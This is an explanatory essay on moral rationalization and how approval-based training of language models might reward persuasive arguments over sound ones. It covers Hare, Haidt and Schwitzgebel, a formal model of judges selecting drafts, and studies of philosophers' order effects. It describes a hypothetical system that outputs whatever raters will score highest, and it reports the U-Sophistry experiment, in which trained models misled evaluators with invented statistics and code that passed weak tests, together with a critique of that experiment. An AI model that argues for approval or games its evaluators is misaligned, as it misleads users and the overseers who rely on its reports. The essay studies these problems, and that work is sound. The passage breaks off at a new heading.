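# Persuasive moral rationalization mistaken for superior moral insight

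## What moral rationalization is and how it differs from moral insight

Moral rationalization means giving moral reasons for a conclusion that was reached because of something else. A manager rationalizes when he turns down a candidate because he dislikes her, then justifies the decision with a principle of fairness. Rationalization also matters for artificial intelligence because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral questions in fluent prose, and their developers train them partly on people's approval of their answers. Such a model could seem wiser about ethics than the people who consult it when it is only better at producing arguments they find convincing or pleasing. This mistake is easy to make because a real advance in ethics might also look wrong to most people at first.

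### Two systems, one argument

Suppose two AI systems receive the same question about wills and give the same answer, word for word. The answer is that well-off parents act wrongly if they leave their money to their grown children. The stated reasons are that the money would add little to lives that are already comfortable, that it would instead save several strangers from diseases that are cheap to prevent, and that kinship cannot make a small gain in comfort outweigh a life. Most people reject the conclusion.

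The first system reached the conclusion by weighing the relevant considerations, including those against it, such as the special duties of parents. The second system wrote several hundred drafts defending various conclusions, predicted how a panel of raters would score each one, and output the draft with the highest predicted score. The raters happened to favour a surprising conclusion that seemed to follow from premises they already held.

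A reader can't tell the two answers apart from the text alone. Philosophers use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from an imitation that produces the same text. The systems differ in how they would have answered under other conditions. If the cheap treatments had not worked, the first system would have reached another conclusion, but the second would have done so only if the raters were likely to notice. If the panel had put family loyalty above everything, the second system would have defended inheritance, while the first would have given the same answer as before.

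The first system's answer may be a moral insight, which is a moral judgment that improves on earlier ones and that the judge holds because of the considerations that support it. But careful weighing can still go wrong. If the system relied on a charity's inflated figures, its answer was an honest error. The system based its conclusion on the considerations it weighed, one of which was false, and correcting the figures would change the conclusion.

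The second system's answer is moral rationalization because predicted approval determined the conclusion, and the reasons came with it. The answer is also sophistry if its argument persuades despite supporting the conclusion poorly, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Deliberate deception requires an intent to make readers believe something one thinks is false. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, excuse or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic system would have looked for signs of what this user hoped to hear, and would have told an anxious parent that the will was fine.

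Some writers use "sophistry" more narrowly. In *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*, Clark and Bringsjord (2024) hold that a sophist must know that the argument is, or could well be, invalid or built on a false premise. They conclude that chatbots are not sophists because, in their view, a language model holds only numbers and has no beliefs about its arguments. They instead class chatbots as "bullshitters" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speakers with no concern for truth. Whether language models have anything like beliefs is still disputed. The broader definition has the advantage that it does not depend on the answer, since a bad argument that persuades does the same harm to the listener whatever its producer believed.

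Clark had built something close to the second system by 2010, without a language model. His "lying machine" stores beliefs about the world separately from beliefs about what its audience believes. Given a conclusion to promote, it uses a psychological theory of the mistakes people make in reasoning to search for the chain of steps its audience will find easiest to follow. A puzzle about a hand of cards shows one such mistake. Exactly one of these two statements is true: "if there is a king in the hand, there is an ace" and "if there is no king in the hand, there is an ace." Nearly everyone infers that there is an ace. But one of the statements must be false, and an "if–then" statement of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The second part of both statements is "there is an ace," so there is no ace in the hand.

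Clark tested the machine's arguments on problems where the intuitive answer is correct and problems where it is wrong. People working alone did better on the first kind by 22.2 percentage points. Among people who read the machine's arguments, the gap was 68.3 points. In another experiment, participants saw a machine-made fallacy next to a valid argument for the opposite answer, and they tended to prefer the fallacy. These were logic puzzles, and the machine was designed on the assumption that people make errors, so the figures do not carry over to moral advice. They do show that searching for arguments an audience will find credible can produce arguments that persuade people more than correct ones do.

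### How approval comes to stand in for quality

Nobody designs a chatbot to work like the lying machine. The worry is that ordinary training pushes in the same direction.

In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, developers feed the model an enormous body of text and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including a moral argument in the style of a sermon, a philosophy paper or a forum quarrel. Pretraining favours the likely continuation, which may or may not be sound.

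Human-feedback training comes afterwards. It adjusts the model so that it produces answers that people, or a model trained on people's choices, rate highly. In the standard version raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They choose the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts the raters' choice:

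P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of 2 points, for example, corresponds to an 88 percent chance that a rater prefers A. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to raise the expected score of its answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

This procedure has no term for whether an answer is good. It reinforces an unsound argument that 88 percent of raters prefer as strongly as a sound one that 88 percent prefer. Using preference in place of quality does little damage when raters can check the answer, as with a sum or a program they can run. Raters can't check a moral argument against a known answer, so they have to judge it by how plausible it seems to them. Whatever makes the argument seem plausible is then rewarded, including its tone and its agreement with what raters already think, as well as its merits.

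Human-feedback training could produce either system. Weighing the considerations properly is one way to earn high ratings, perhaps often the best way, so a model might learn to do that instead of rationalizing.

### What it would mean to surpass human ethics

Claiming that an AI system reasons about ethics better than people do requires a standard of "better". The philosopher R. M. Hare set out an influential one in his lecture *Moral Conflicts* (1978) and developed it in his book *Moral Thinking* (1981). He described two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they absorbed in childhood, such as keeping promises. At the critical level, they work out what to do when these principles conflict, and which principles to have in the first place.

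Hare imagined an archangel to show what critical thinking would be in its pure form. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. In a new situation, he sees all its properties at once, including the consequences of every alternative. He then forms a prescription that he can accept for everyone in that situation, whichever position he himself is to occupy. For Hare, the right act is the one the archangel would prescribe, and human principles are working approximations to the archangel's judgments.

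On this view, a reasoner closer to the archangel would sometimes contradict common opinion. Principles simple enough for people to learn will give wrong answers in unusual cases, and well-brought-up people will find the correct answers repugnant. The unpopularity of the verdict on wills is therefore weaker evidence against it than one might think.

Hare thought that the logic of moral words, fully understood, leads the archangel to utilitarianism, which means doing what is best overall for everyone affected. Thomas Nagel, reviewing *Moral Thinking* in the *London Review of Books*, denied that logic alone leads to this conclusion. He argued that one can also reach universal prescriptions by asking what anyone in the situation would have reason to do, and that some answers to that question let people give extra weight to their own concerns. In the example, Hare's archangel would probably side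 with the strangers, whereas a reasoner of the kind Nagel allows could have the same facts and the same freedom from bias and still let parents favour their children. The meaning of "better than human" is therefore clearer when it refers to being better informed, more consistent or less self-serving than when it refers to having the right principles.

Hare also warned that people who overrate their own powers and try to play the archangel risk becoming "fallen archangels". He wrote that when we are under stress and short of time, we easily "'cook' our critical thinking to suit our own interest". His example is a liar in trouble who persuades himself that the lie does him great good and others little harm, when, viewed impartially, its indirect harms would be much greater than the gains. Firm moral dispositions exist partly to prevent this kind of self-serving reasoning.

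He noticed that one person can also do this to another. A gifted novelist can make a rare case in which marital fidelity ends in misery seem common, leading readers to give up the principle. These readers make the same mistake as someone who stops wearing a seat belt after hearing of a driver whom a belt would have trapped in a burning car. If belts reduce injury in 95 percent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 percent, it is foolish to stop wearing one because of that story, even if it is true.

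### Rationalization in people

Hare offered his warning as common sense. Psychologists have since studied how far people's stated moral reasons produce their judgments. Their findings matter for AI because models learn from human moral argument and because human judges then rate what the models produce.

The best-known account of moral rationalization is Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told people about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most listeners immediately said it was wrong and only then looked for reasons. They mentioned inbreeding, then remembered the contraception. They mentioned emotional harm, although the story rules it out. Many ended by saying that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew. Haidt proposed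 that moral judgment usually comes from a quick intuition, and that people reason afterward, when asked for a justification, like a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge weighing a case.

Haidt also suggested that when a moral argument changes a listener's mind, it typically does so by triggering a new intuition, and its logic has little effect. If that is right, raters who find an argument persuasive may be reporting the intuition it triggered.

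Haidt proposed the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, and he allowed that people can reason their way to a judgment against their first intuition, though he thought this was rare. The evidence has weaknesses. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, a later review, notes several critiques of the Julie and Mark interviews, including doubts that participants believed the incest was harmless. If they did not, some of the reasons the interviewer dismissed may have been their real ones. Another review, *Moral judgment as information processing*, points out that most research on motivated reasoning concerns judgments about oneself, such as how clever or healthy one is, while moral judgments are often about strangers. It does accept that people's moral judgments can bias their later reasoning.

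A cleaner demonstration used a magic trick. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a two-page survey on a clipboard. About half rated their agreement with 12 general moral principles, and the rest with 12 statements about current issues, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a second set of statements, some of which had the opposite meaning. The ratings didn't change, so a participant who had agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

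The experimenter then asked them to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed. 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Three independent raters, who did not know what anyone had originally marked, judged which side each explanation supported. By their unanimous ratings, 53 percent of participants argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. The undetected reversals moved people's stated opinions by an average of 4.4 points, so indifference does not explain the result. People who had marked 1 or 9 noticed more often, but they still missed about a third of the reversals. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

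These participants gave reasons for a conclusion that came from the survey sheet. Hall and colleagues observe that the result is also a problem for Haidt, because if a moral gut feeling had been guiding people, the reversed statement should have felt wrong. The result does show that a person can give a coherent moral argument, apparently in good faith, for a position that the argument played no part in producing.

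### When giving reasons afterwards is a fault

In rationalization, as Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) describe it in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, something that is no evidence for a conclusion makes a person favour it, and then also biases the search for reasons and the standard those reasons have to meet. The person must at least half believe the reasons, so a deliberate lie does not count. Finding reasons after reaching a conclusion is common and often harmless. In the paper's example, a reader who expects an ice cream trade group's study of the health benefits of ice cream to be flawed, and looks for the flaw, is doing nothing wrong.

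Schwitzgebel and Ellis's central case is Dana, who buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that a man who cannot count should not sell newspapers, that last week's papers were wet, and that everyone keeps extra change. They suggest asking whether she would have stayed about as confident without those reasons, either finding others or giving up on justification, and whether she would have thought the reasons good enough if she had not wanted the money. For Dana, the answer would be yes to the first question and no to the second. The second system shows much the same pattern. It would print the next-best draft if its argument about wills were unavailable, and nothing would favor the argument it chose without the predicted approval.

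Training in moral philosophy does not seem to protect people from rationalization. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which the order of moral dilemmas swayed professional philosophers' verdicts as much as other people's. The philosophers were also at least as likely as others to later endorse a general principle that made the swayed verdict look reasoned. Skill in argument can make rationalization worse, because it gives people more ways to defend what they already favour. For example, an ethicist who wants to steal a library book can find a justification in several moral theories. A language model trained on most of the published literature has even more arguments available than an ethicist does.

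In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), Cushman partly defends rationalization, arguing that it can carry useful information from one part of the mind to another. Instinct, habit and social custom guide much of what people do, without any beliefs or desires about those actions. But evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences, so the actions they produce tend to be sensible. When people explain such an action by beliefs and desires they did not have, and then adopt them, they may end up with true beliefs. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction". For example, pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain seafood because custom forbids it. A woman who decides that she avoids the fish because they are dangerous is mistaken about her reason, but most of them are in fact dangerous.

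Cushman compares the process to a Bayesian inference that runs backwards from the action:

P(desires, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs)

The first factor on the right measures how well a set of desires and beliefs would explain the action, and the second measures how likely that set was to begin with. Someone who instinctively recoils from a snake can conclude that snakes bite. Believing that snakes shoot crossbows would explain the recoil equally well, but everything else she knows rules it out.

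The argument has some force for the case of the wills. Parents who leave money to their children mostly follow custom, and the reasons they give when challenged may be poor ones made up on the spot. The custom could still reflect something worth knowing about families, so the clever system may win the argument and be wrong. But Cushman's defence mainly concerns explaining one's actions and touches only briefly on defending beliefs. His reply to commentators, *Rationalization as representational exchange* (2020), distinguishes his kind of rationalization from ordinary motivated reasoning, which has different functions and consequences, and Dana's case looks like the ordinary kind. The defence also depends on what shaped the behaviour. If selection for approval shaped a model's answers, reasoning backwards from them would reveal what raters approve of, which is informative about ethics only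 as far as the raters are right.

### A rationalization that is also a sound argument

Even if the argument about wills is sound, with true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, the second system printed it because of its predicted score. Is this still rationalization?

By the definitions used here, a good argument can still be a rationalization, because rationalization concerns what determined the conclusion. It is not sophistry, because sophistry concerns how well an argument supports its conclusion. It is normal for a rationalization to contain a good argument. Schwitzgebel and Ellis grant that even a habitual rationalizer will sometimes find reasons that a careful judge would accept, so they treat their two questions as symptoms of rationalization, not as a definition. Clark and Bringsjord's lying machine can likewise produce a good argument from true premises to a true conclusion,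 and it will use one when that is the most credible option.

The second system lacks moral insight, because the considerations did not bring it to its conclusion. A reader of the same page may well gain that insight by checking the premises, finding that they hold and changing her mind because of them. Schwitzgebel and Ellis consider the reply that only the reader's insight matters, just as chemists do not care that the structure of benzene is said to have come to its discoverer in a dream. They doubt that this reply offers much comfort in ethics, where the quality of an argument is hard to assess and a whole community's rationalizations may be biased in the same direction. Shared bias is a greater worry with a language model, since a single model can bring the same slant to millions of conversations.

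The sound argument gives a reader little reason to trust the system's next one, because the system would have printed an unsound draft in the same confident prose if the raters had scored it higher. Someone who checks the argument about wills, finds it good and then takes the system's word on euthanasia has wrongly inferred from one sound argument that the system is reliable. How far a reader should discount an argument because of its source is a separate question.

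Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe how a rationalizer can reform through "basis shifting", in which a person starts with a biased opinion, later finds fully satisfactory grounds for it, and from then on holds it on those grounds. Something similar could happen during training if a model that began by imitating good moral arguments came to depend on the considerations in them. Its answer about wills might read exactly as before, but the shift would show when the facts changed, for instance when someone told the model that the cheap treatments did not work.

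## Why judging a moral argument can be harder than producing one

Human-feedback training rewards whatever raters prefer, so its effect on moral reasoning depends on how well raters can recognise a sound argument. A language model can write a hundred arguments about inheritance in a few minutes. A few may be excellent, but someone has to find them. The generation-evaluation gap is the difference between the ability to produce moral arguments and the ability to tell which are sound. People who judge arguments better than they write them can train a model to argue better than they do. But if the model's skill at writing arguments exceeds their ability to judge them, training may mostly improve how its arguments look.

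### Recognising good philosophy

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, holds that people can generally recognise philosophy that is better than anything they could write. His example is that it is easier to see that the work of the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit is very good than to match it. If this holds generally, philosophers could train an AI system to be somewhat better at philosophy than they are. Adelstein proposes that each generation of systems then grade the next.

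Judging is often easier than producing in other fields too. People who can't play the piano can often tell a fine pianist from a mediocre one, and checking a finished crossword is easier than solving it. Adelstein concedes that this advantage might disappear at some level of skill, but he would find it a bit surprising if it did so abruptly.

The Parfit example is less clear than it looks, because plenty of philosophers admire Parfit and think he is wrong. They recognise his clarity, his inventive cases and the range of objections he anticipates, but these qualities don't establish whether a given argument is sound, which is what a rater of moral arguments needs to know. Adelstein wants his graders to mark skill in reasoning, not agreement with the conclusion. He also grants that the ideal Kantian, who bases duty on principles everyone could act on, might be neither better nor worse as a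 philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. In that case, grading for skill would make Kantians and utilitarians more skilful without showing who is right.

He answers that enough competence probably does reveal the truth of certain moral theories, just as some competence in biology lets a person see that the theory of evolution is true. But biologists had evidence from fossils, breeding experiments and eventually DNA, as well as each other's arguments.

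Readers of Parfit also know that he wrote what they are reading. In a blog post that Daily Nous excerpted in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that experts need evidence of an argument's quality besides the argument itself, though he agrees that who wrote it doesn't affect whether it is sound. He says experts have little time and lose track of the details when a topic is even slightly outside their speciality. Knowing that a respected colleague wrote a text, or that a demanding journal accepted it, helps them decide how far to trust it.

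One reader who commented on the excerpt had asked Claude to continue some half-written papers. The reader found parts of the result hard to follow and had no confidence that they made sense. When the author was human, the reader had always assumed that a difficult passage was worth the effort. So some of what feels like recognising good philosophy may be trust in the author, which readers either lack or misplace when the author is a language model.

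Judges can also reject a sound argument because its conclusion is strange. On the podcast of Forethought, the research group that published his essay, Adelstein and the host, Fin Moorhouse, discussed whether people could tell that an AI system was superhuman at philosophy. They also discussed the danger that people would select against moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. People could reject the argument about wills for this reason even if every step were correct.

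### Hands, proofs and moral arguments

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, drew a much less hopeful comparison in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). Image generators at the time produced attractive landscapes but often drew hands with four or six fingers or two thumbs. Dai expected this problem to be solved soon, because anyone can spot a bad hand and give developers quick feedback. People also understand how hands are built and can take more photographs if they need more training data.

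Dai thinks philosophy poses the same difficulties for AI as generating images of hands. High-quality examples are scarce and make up a small share of the training data, and much of what is labelled "philosophy" is unhelpful. But the remedies for hands aren't available for philosophy, because nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy, the principles behind it are poorly understood, and it is hard to tell how well a system is doing.

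Dai was right that AI-drawn hands would improve, and he later added a note saying they had. He also reported that leading models of early 2025 could not count the fingers in a picture. Shown an image with eight fingers, three models answered ten and a fourth answered twelve. Those models are long out of date, but for a while AI systems were better at drawing hands than at checking them.

A commenter suggested that the landscapes might have been just as bad as the hands, but that people notice errors in hands and faces more easily than errors in a hillside. Another commenter doubted this, observing that people often overlook gross errors in illustrations, such as a figure with two left hands. If the first commenter is even partly right, Dai's worry is more serious, because how good a moral argument seems may depend as much on what readers happen to notice as on what the argument contains.

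A commenter also objected that philosophy isn't special, because training on human ratings always favours outputs that look good to people over outputs that are good. The commenter gave economic policy as another example. On this view, researchers should work on the general problem of rewarding honest and competent behaviour. Dai replied that a society can probably recover from bad economic policies. He also feared that developers would optimise AI systems for persuasion, leaving people without a defence against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments.

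The objection seems right about the mechanism, but moral and economic mistakes differ in what happens afterward. A bad economic policy eventually shows up in prices and unemployment, and voters or economists can then revise their opinion of whoever recommended it. A mistaken moral view may produce no such signal. For example, people who held slaves could become rich and remain sure of their justifications.

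There is also a case for treating philosophy as one science among others, which the post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) draws from the work of Williamson, a longtime Oxford philosopher. He holds that philosophy is a science in the way mathematics is, and that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from one another. He also holds that it advances through many small contributions, not a few visionary leaps. If so, an AI system that can do the work of the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too. In the post, Dai's view is still judged more likely to be right. One reason for doubt, raised in a reply to the post, is that logic and set theory give mathematicians an imperfect but workable account of what a proof is, while philosophers have nothing like it for their own subject.

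The contrast with mathematics became much sharper in 2026, when AI systems proved several long-standing conjectures and proof checkers such as Lean confirmed several of the proofs. A proof checker is a program that tests every step against the rules of logic. It lets mathematicians tell whether a proof is correct even if they could never have found it themselves and may struggle to follow it.

A philosopher could also write out the argument about wills in a formal language and have Lean check it. One premise would be that kinship cannot make a small gain in comfort outweigh a life. Lean would confirm that the conclusion follows, but it would do the same for an argument whose premise gave kinship that power, so it couldn't settle the dispute, which is about the premise. Formal methods can do more in some parts of ethics, for instance by proving that several attractive principles contradict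 one another, but people then have to decide which principle to give up. Williamson recommends that philosophers build formal models with testable predictions where they can, according to *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better* (2025), a talk on his methods. The more of ethics that can be handled this way, the less people have to rely on plausibility to judge moral arguments.

Developers can't close the gap by supplying the correct answers either. Carlsmith (2026) points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. Being able to check answers easily in those fields but not in philosophy would produce such a lag.

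### What selection does to soundness

A small model shows how much depends on the judge. Suppose a language model writes 100 arguments and a judge keeps the one that seems best. The judge gives each argument a score

S = Q + P

where Q is the argument's soundness and P is whatever else makes it persuasive, such as its tone or its agreement with the judge's opinions. Both vary around an average of 0 in the bell-shaped pattern of a normal distribution. Q has a standard deviation of 1 and P has a standard deviation of s, so a large s describes a judge who is easily swayed by things that don't matter. Matthew Braham, a commenter at Daily Nous, gave an everyday example of P. While marking 49 ethics exams, he found that he was lenient with elegant handwriting and harsh with scrawl.

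Start with the case where P is unrelated to Q. A judge who could see Q directly would pick an argument with an expected soundness of 2.51, because that is the expected maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. The actual judge sees only S, which has a standard deviation of √(1 + s²). The winning score is therefore expected to be 2.51 × √(1 + s²). On average, only a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of a high score is due to soundness. Multiplying the two gives

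expected Q of the winner = 2.51 / √(1 + s²)

When s is 1, the winner has an expected soundness of 1.77. When s is 3, this falls to 0.79, although the winner is 2.38 standard deviations above average in persuasiveness. The batch probably contained an argument with a soundness of about 2.5, but the judge usually didn't choose it, so the loss of about 1.7 standard deviations came entirely from the judging.

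Choosing by score still beats choosing at random in this case. That can change if the features that persuade tend to go with unsoundness. Let ρ be the correlation between Q and P. The formula becomes

expected Q of the winner = 2.51 × (1 + ρs) / √(1 + s² + 2ρs)

When s is 3 and ρ is −0.5, the winner's expected soundness is −0.47, so the judge would do better to pick an argument at random. Selection lowers soundness once ρ is below −1/s, which is about −0.33 when s is 3. This can't happen when s is 1 or less, because a correlation can't be lower than −1. When ρ is below the threshold, choosing from more drafts lowers the winner's expected soundness further. In this example, it drops from −0.47 with 100 drafts to −0.61 with 1,000.

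| Spread of persuasiveness (s) | Correlation with soundness (ρ) | How often the judge prefers the sounder of two arguments | Expected soundness of the best-scored of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 74% | 1.74 |
| 3 | 0 | 60% | 0.79 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 44% | −0.47 |

Even the worst judge in the table prefers the sounder of two arguments 44 percent of the time, which would be hard to tell from guessing in a short trial.

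It isn't obvious whether ρ is positive or negative in ethics. Good reasons often persuade people because they are good, and fallacies put off readers who notice them. But someone arguing carefully about wills has to admit that parents have special duties and that charities' figures are uncertain, and each admission gives the reader a reason to stop agreeing. An argument that leaves these points out may read better. Arguments for new moral views are at a further disadvantage because agreement with existing opinion is part of P. Measuring ρ or s would require an agreed measure of moral soundness, which we don't have.

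The model treats soundness as a single number, although an argument can have true premises and a gap in its reasoning. It also assumes that extreme persuasiveness is no more common than a normal distribution implies. If extremely persuasive arguments are more common than that, while extremely sound ones are not, a long search will select mostly for persuasiveness. The model describes choosing among finished drafts, whereas training changes what the language model writes. Its judge reads each argument only once, but real judges can reread, ask questions and change their minds the next day, which should reduce s.

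Judges can also work in panels. If different things sway each judge, averaging the scores of nine judges reduces s from 3 to 1 and raises the expected soundness of the winner from 0.79 to 1.77. If the same things sway all nine, averaging leaves both figures unchanged.

### Training against a judge who cannot check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that seemed to show this kind of selection in ordinary human-feedback training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers used reading and programming tasks with known answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct. They called the effect "U-Sophistry", with the U standing for "unintended".

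In the reading task, a language model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against a reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and separately against one based on chatbot users' general preferences. In the programming task, the language model wrote code and earned a reward if the code passed the two simplest tests. This reward approximated human evaluators, who in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

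The team then had people judge answers to 250 questions per task, without telling them which answers came from before training and which from after. For the reading task, the team hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most people can read in that time. For the programming task, it recruited 10 students, who had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

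Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved of their answers more often and made more mistakes in judging them.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
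| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5 percent on a question with two answers is worse than chance. The models had become better at defending wrong answers. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted made-up statistics and agreed with the model because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model's programs were harder to read, and they passed the tests that evaluators wrote even when they were wrong. Carelessness doesn't explain the errors, since readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers took slightly longer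 over the trained model's code.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast serious doubt on what this result shows about ordinary training. They examined the code and found what they call major bugs. During training on the reading task, the reward model scored answers without access to the passage, so it could not reward answers for being correct. The language model received only the opening of each passage. They estimate that about 86 to 88 percent of these openings lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model could do little except guess and make the guess sound good.

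The critics reran the version based on general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the whole passage, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 49 to 72 percent as the reward rose, the reverse of the original pattern. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, where they found less severe cuts.

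Wen's team answered that they had used weak reward models on purpose, to imitate real judges, who often have no time to check a long source. But the original paper did not mention the missing passages and presented its procedure as standard practice. The paper can no longer support the claim that human-feedback training makes models more misleading when it is done competently.

The evaluators still made real mistakes. Arguments tuned to please a judge who could not check them misled people who could only partly check them. This matters for ethics because moral questions have no missing passage that could be given back to the judge. A reward model that scores arguments about inheritance can't look up whether kinship outweighs a stranger's life, and neither can the raters whose choices it learned from. In that respect, the faulty experiment resembles moral argument more closely than the corrected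 one does. But the model in the faulty experiment lacked information it needed to answer well, whereas a model considering wills can have all the relevant facts. That model might learn to argue soundly even from raters who can't verify its conclusions, if they prefer sound arguments often enough.

### Professional philosophers as judges

Developers may not get better ratings by hiring moral philosophers as raters. Philosophers' training should make them harder to sway with irrelevant features of a case, but in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, the order in which two moral dilemmas were presented swayed them as much as other people.

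The dilemmas are versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side-track where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to shove a heavy man into its path. People tend to condemn the shove whichever case they read first. They also tend to condemn flipping the switch if they read Push first, but to accept it if they read Switch first.

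Schwitzgebel gave some of the first study's figures in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (2011), and he and Cushman published the study as *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). When Switch came first, 54 percent of philosophers rated the two acts as morally equivalent, compared with 73 percent when Push came first. Among those with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 50 and 75 percent. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on Daily Nous, later research has confirmed that philosophers are subject to such effects.

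The order of the dilemmas also seemed to influence which principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of the double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect, which would justify treating Push and Switch differently. In Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (2012), 62 percent of philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who had read Push first. The gap widened to 70 versus 28 percent when a second pair of dilemmas was ordered to have the same influence.

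Schwitzgebel took this as a sign that philosophers were choosing principles to rationalize verdicts that the order had influenced. A commenter objected that adjusting principles to fit judgments about cases is a respectable method in ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that if an irrelevant factor can so easily change whether philosophers endorse a principle, the principle probably doesn't drive their judgments.

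The finding about principles has not held up well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. This time philosophers endorsed the doctrine at nearly the same rate whether they read Switch first (59 percent) or the other dilemma first (62 percent). Some participants read Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim, instead of Push, and this did affect their view of a related principle. Of the philosophers who read Drop, 32 percent later said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22 percent of those who read Push. The evidence that philosophers tailor their principles to manipulated verdicts is therefore mixed.

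The effect on the verdicts themselves did recur, and nothing the researchers tried reduced it. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took a median of 98 seconds on the first dilemma, compared with 49 for the others, but the order swayed them just as much. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem, or expertise on it, were swayed no less. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 percent rated the two acts as equivalent when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42 to 52 percent, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

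Wording mattered even more than order. Participants chose between a programme certain to save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that might save all or none. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, but 32 percent did when the same options were described by how many would be saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent.

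These were verdicts on brief, artificial puzzles, but philosophers may be better at assessing arguments than at reacting to cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research by Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much more skilfully than comparison groups. Philosophers might well catch a missing step in the argument about wills that other raters would miss. But they would still have to judge whether the premise about kinship seemed right, and the same argument could introduce it with a child dying of a curable disease or with a father saving for his daughter's first home. A model trained on philosophers' ratings could learn which opening earns higher ratings, even if nobody intended it to.

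A larger panel of philosophers would not have cancelled the error, because order and wording shifted their verdicts, on average, in a predictable direction. Giving half the panel the cases in reverse order would have helped, but researchers can only correct for an influence this way if they have identified it, as they had with order.

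## What high ratings for AI moral advice show

Researchers have repeatedly asked people to compare language models' answers to moral questions with answers from other people, without saying which was which. Participants have usually rated the models' answers at least as highly as the human ones. But irrelevant features of a text can sway moral judges, including professional philosophers, so a high rating could reflect better reasoning, better presentation or both. The main rating studies used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Newer models may well earn higher ratings, but those would be just as hard to interpret.

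### GPT-4 against undergraduates

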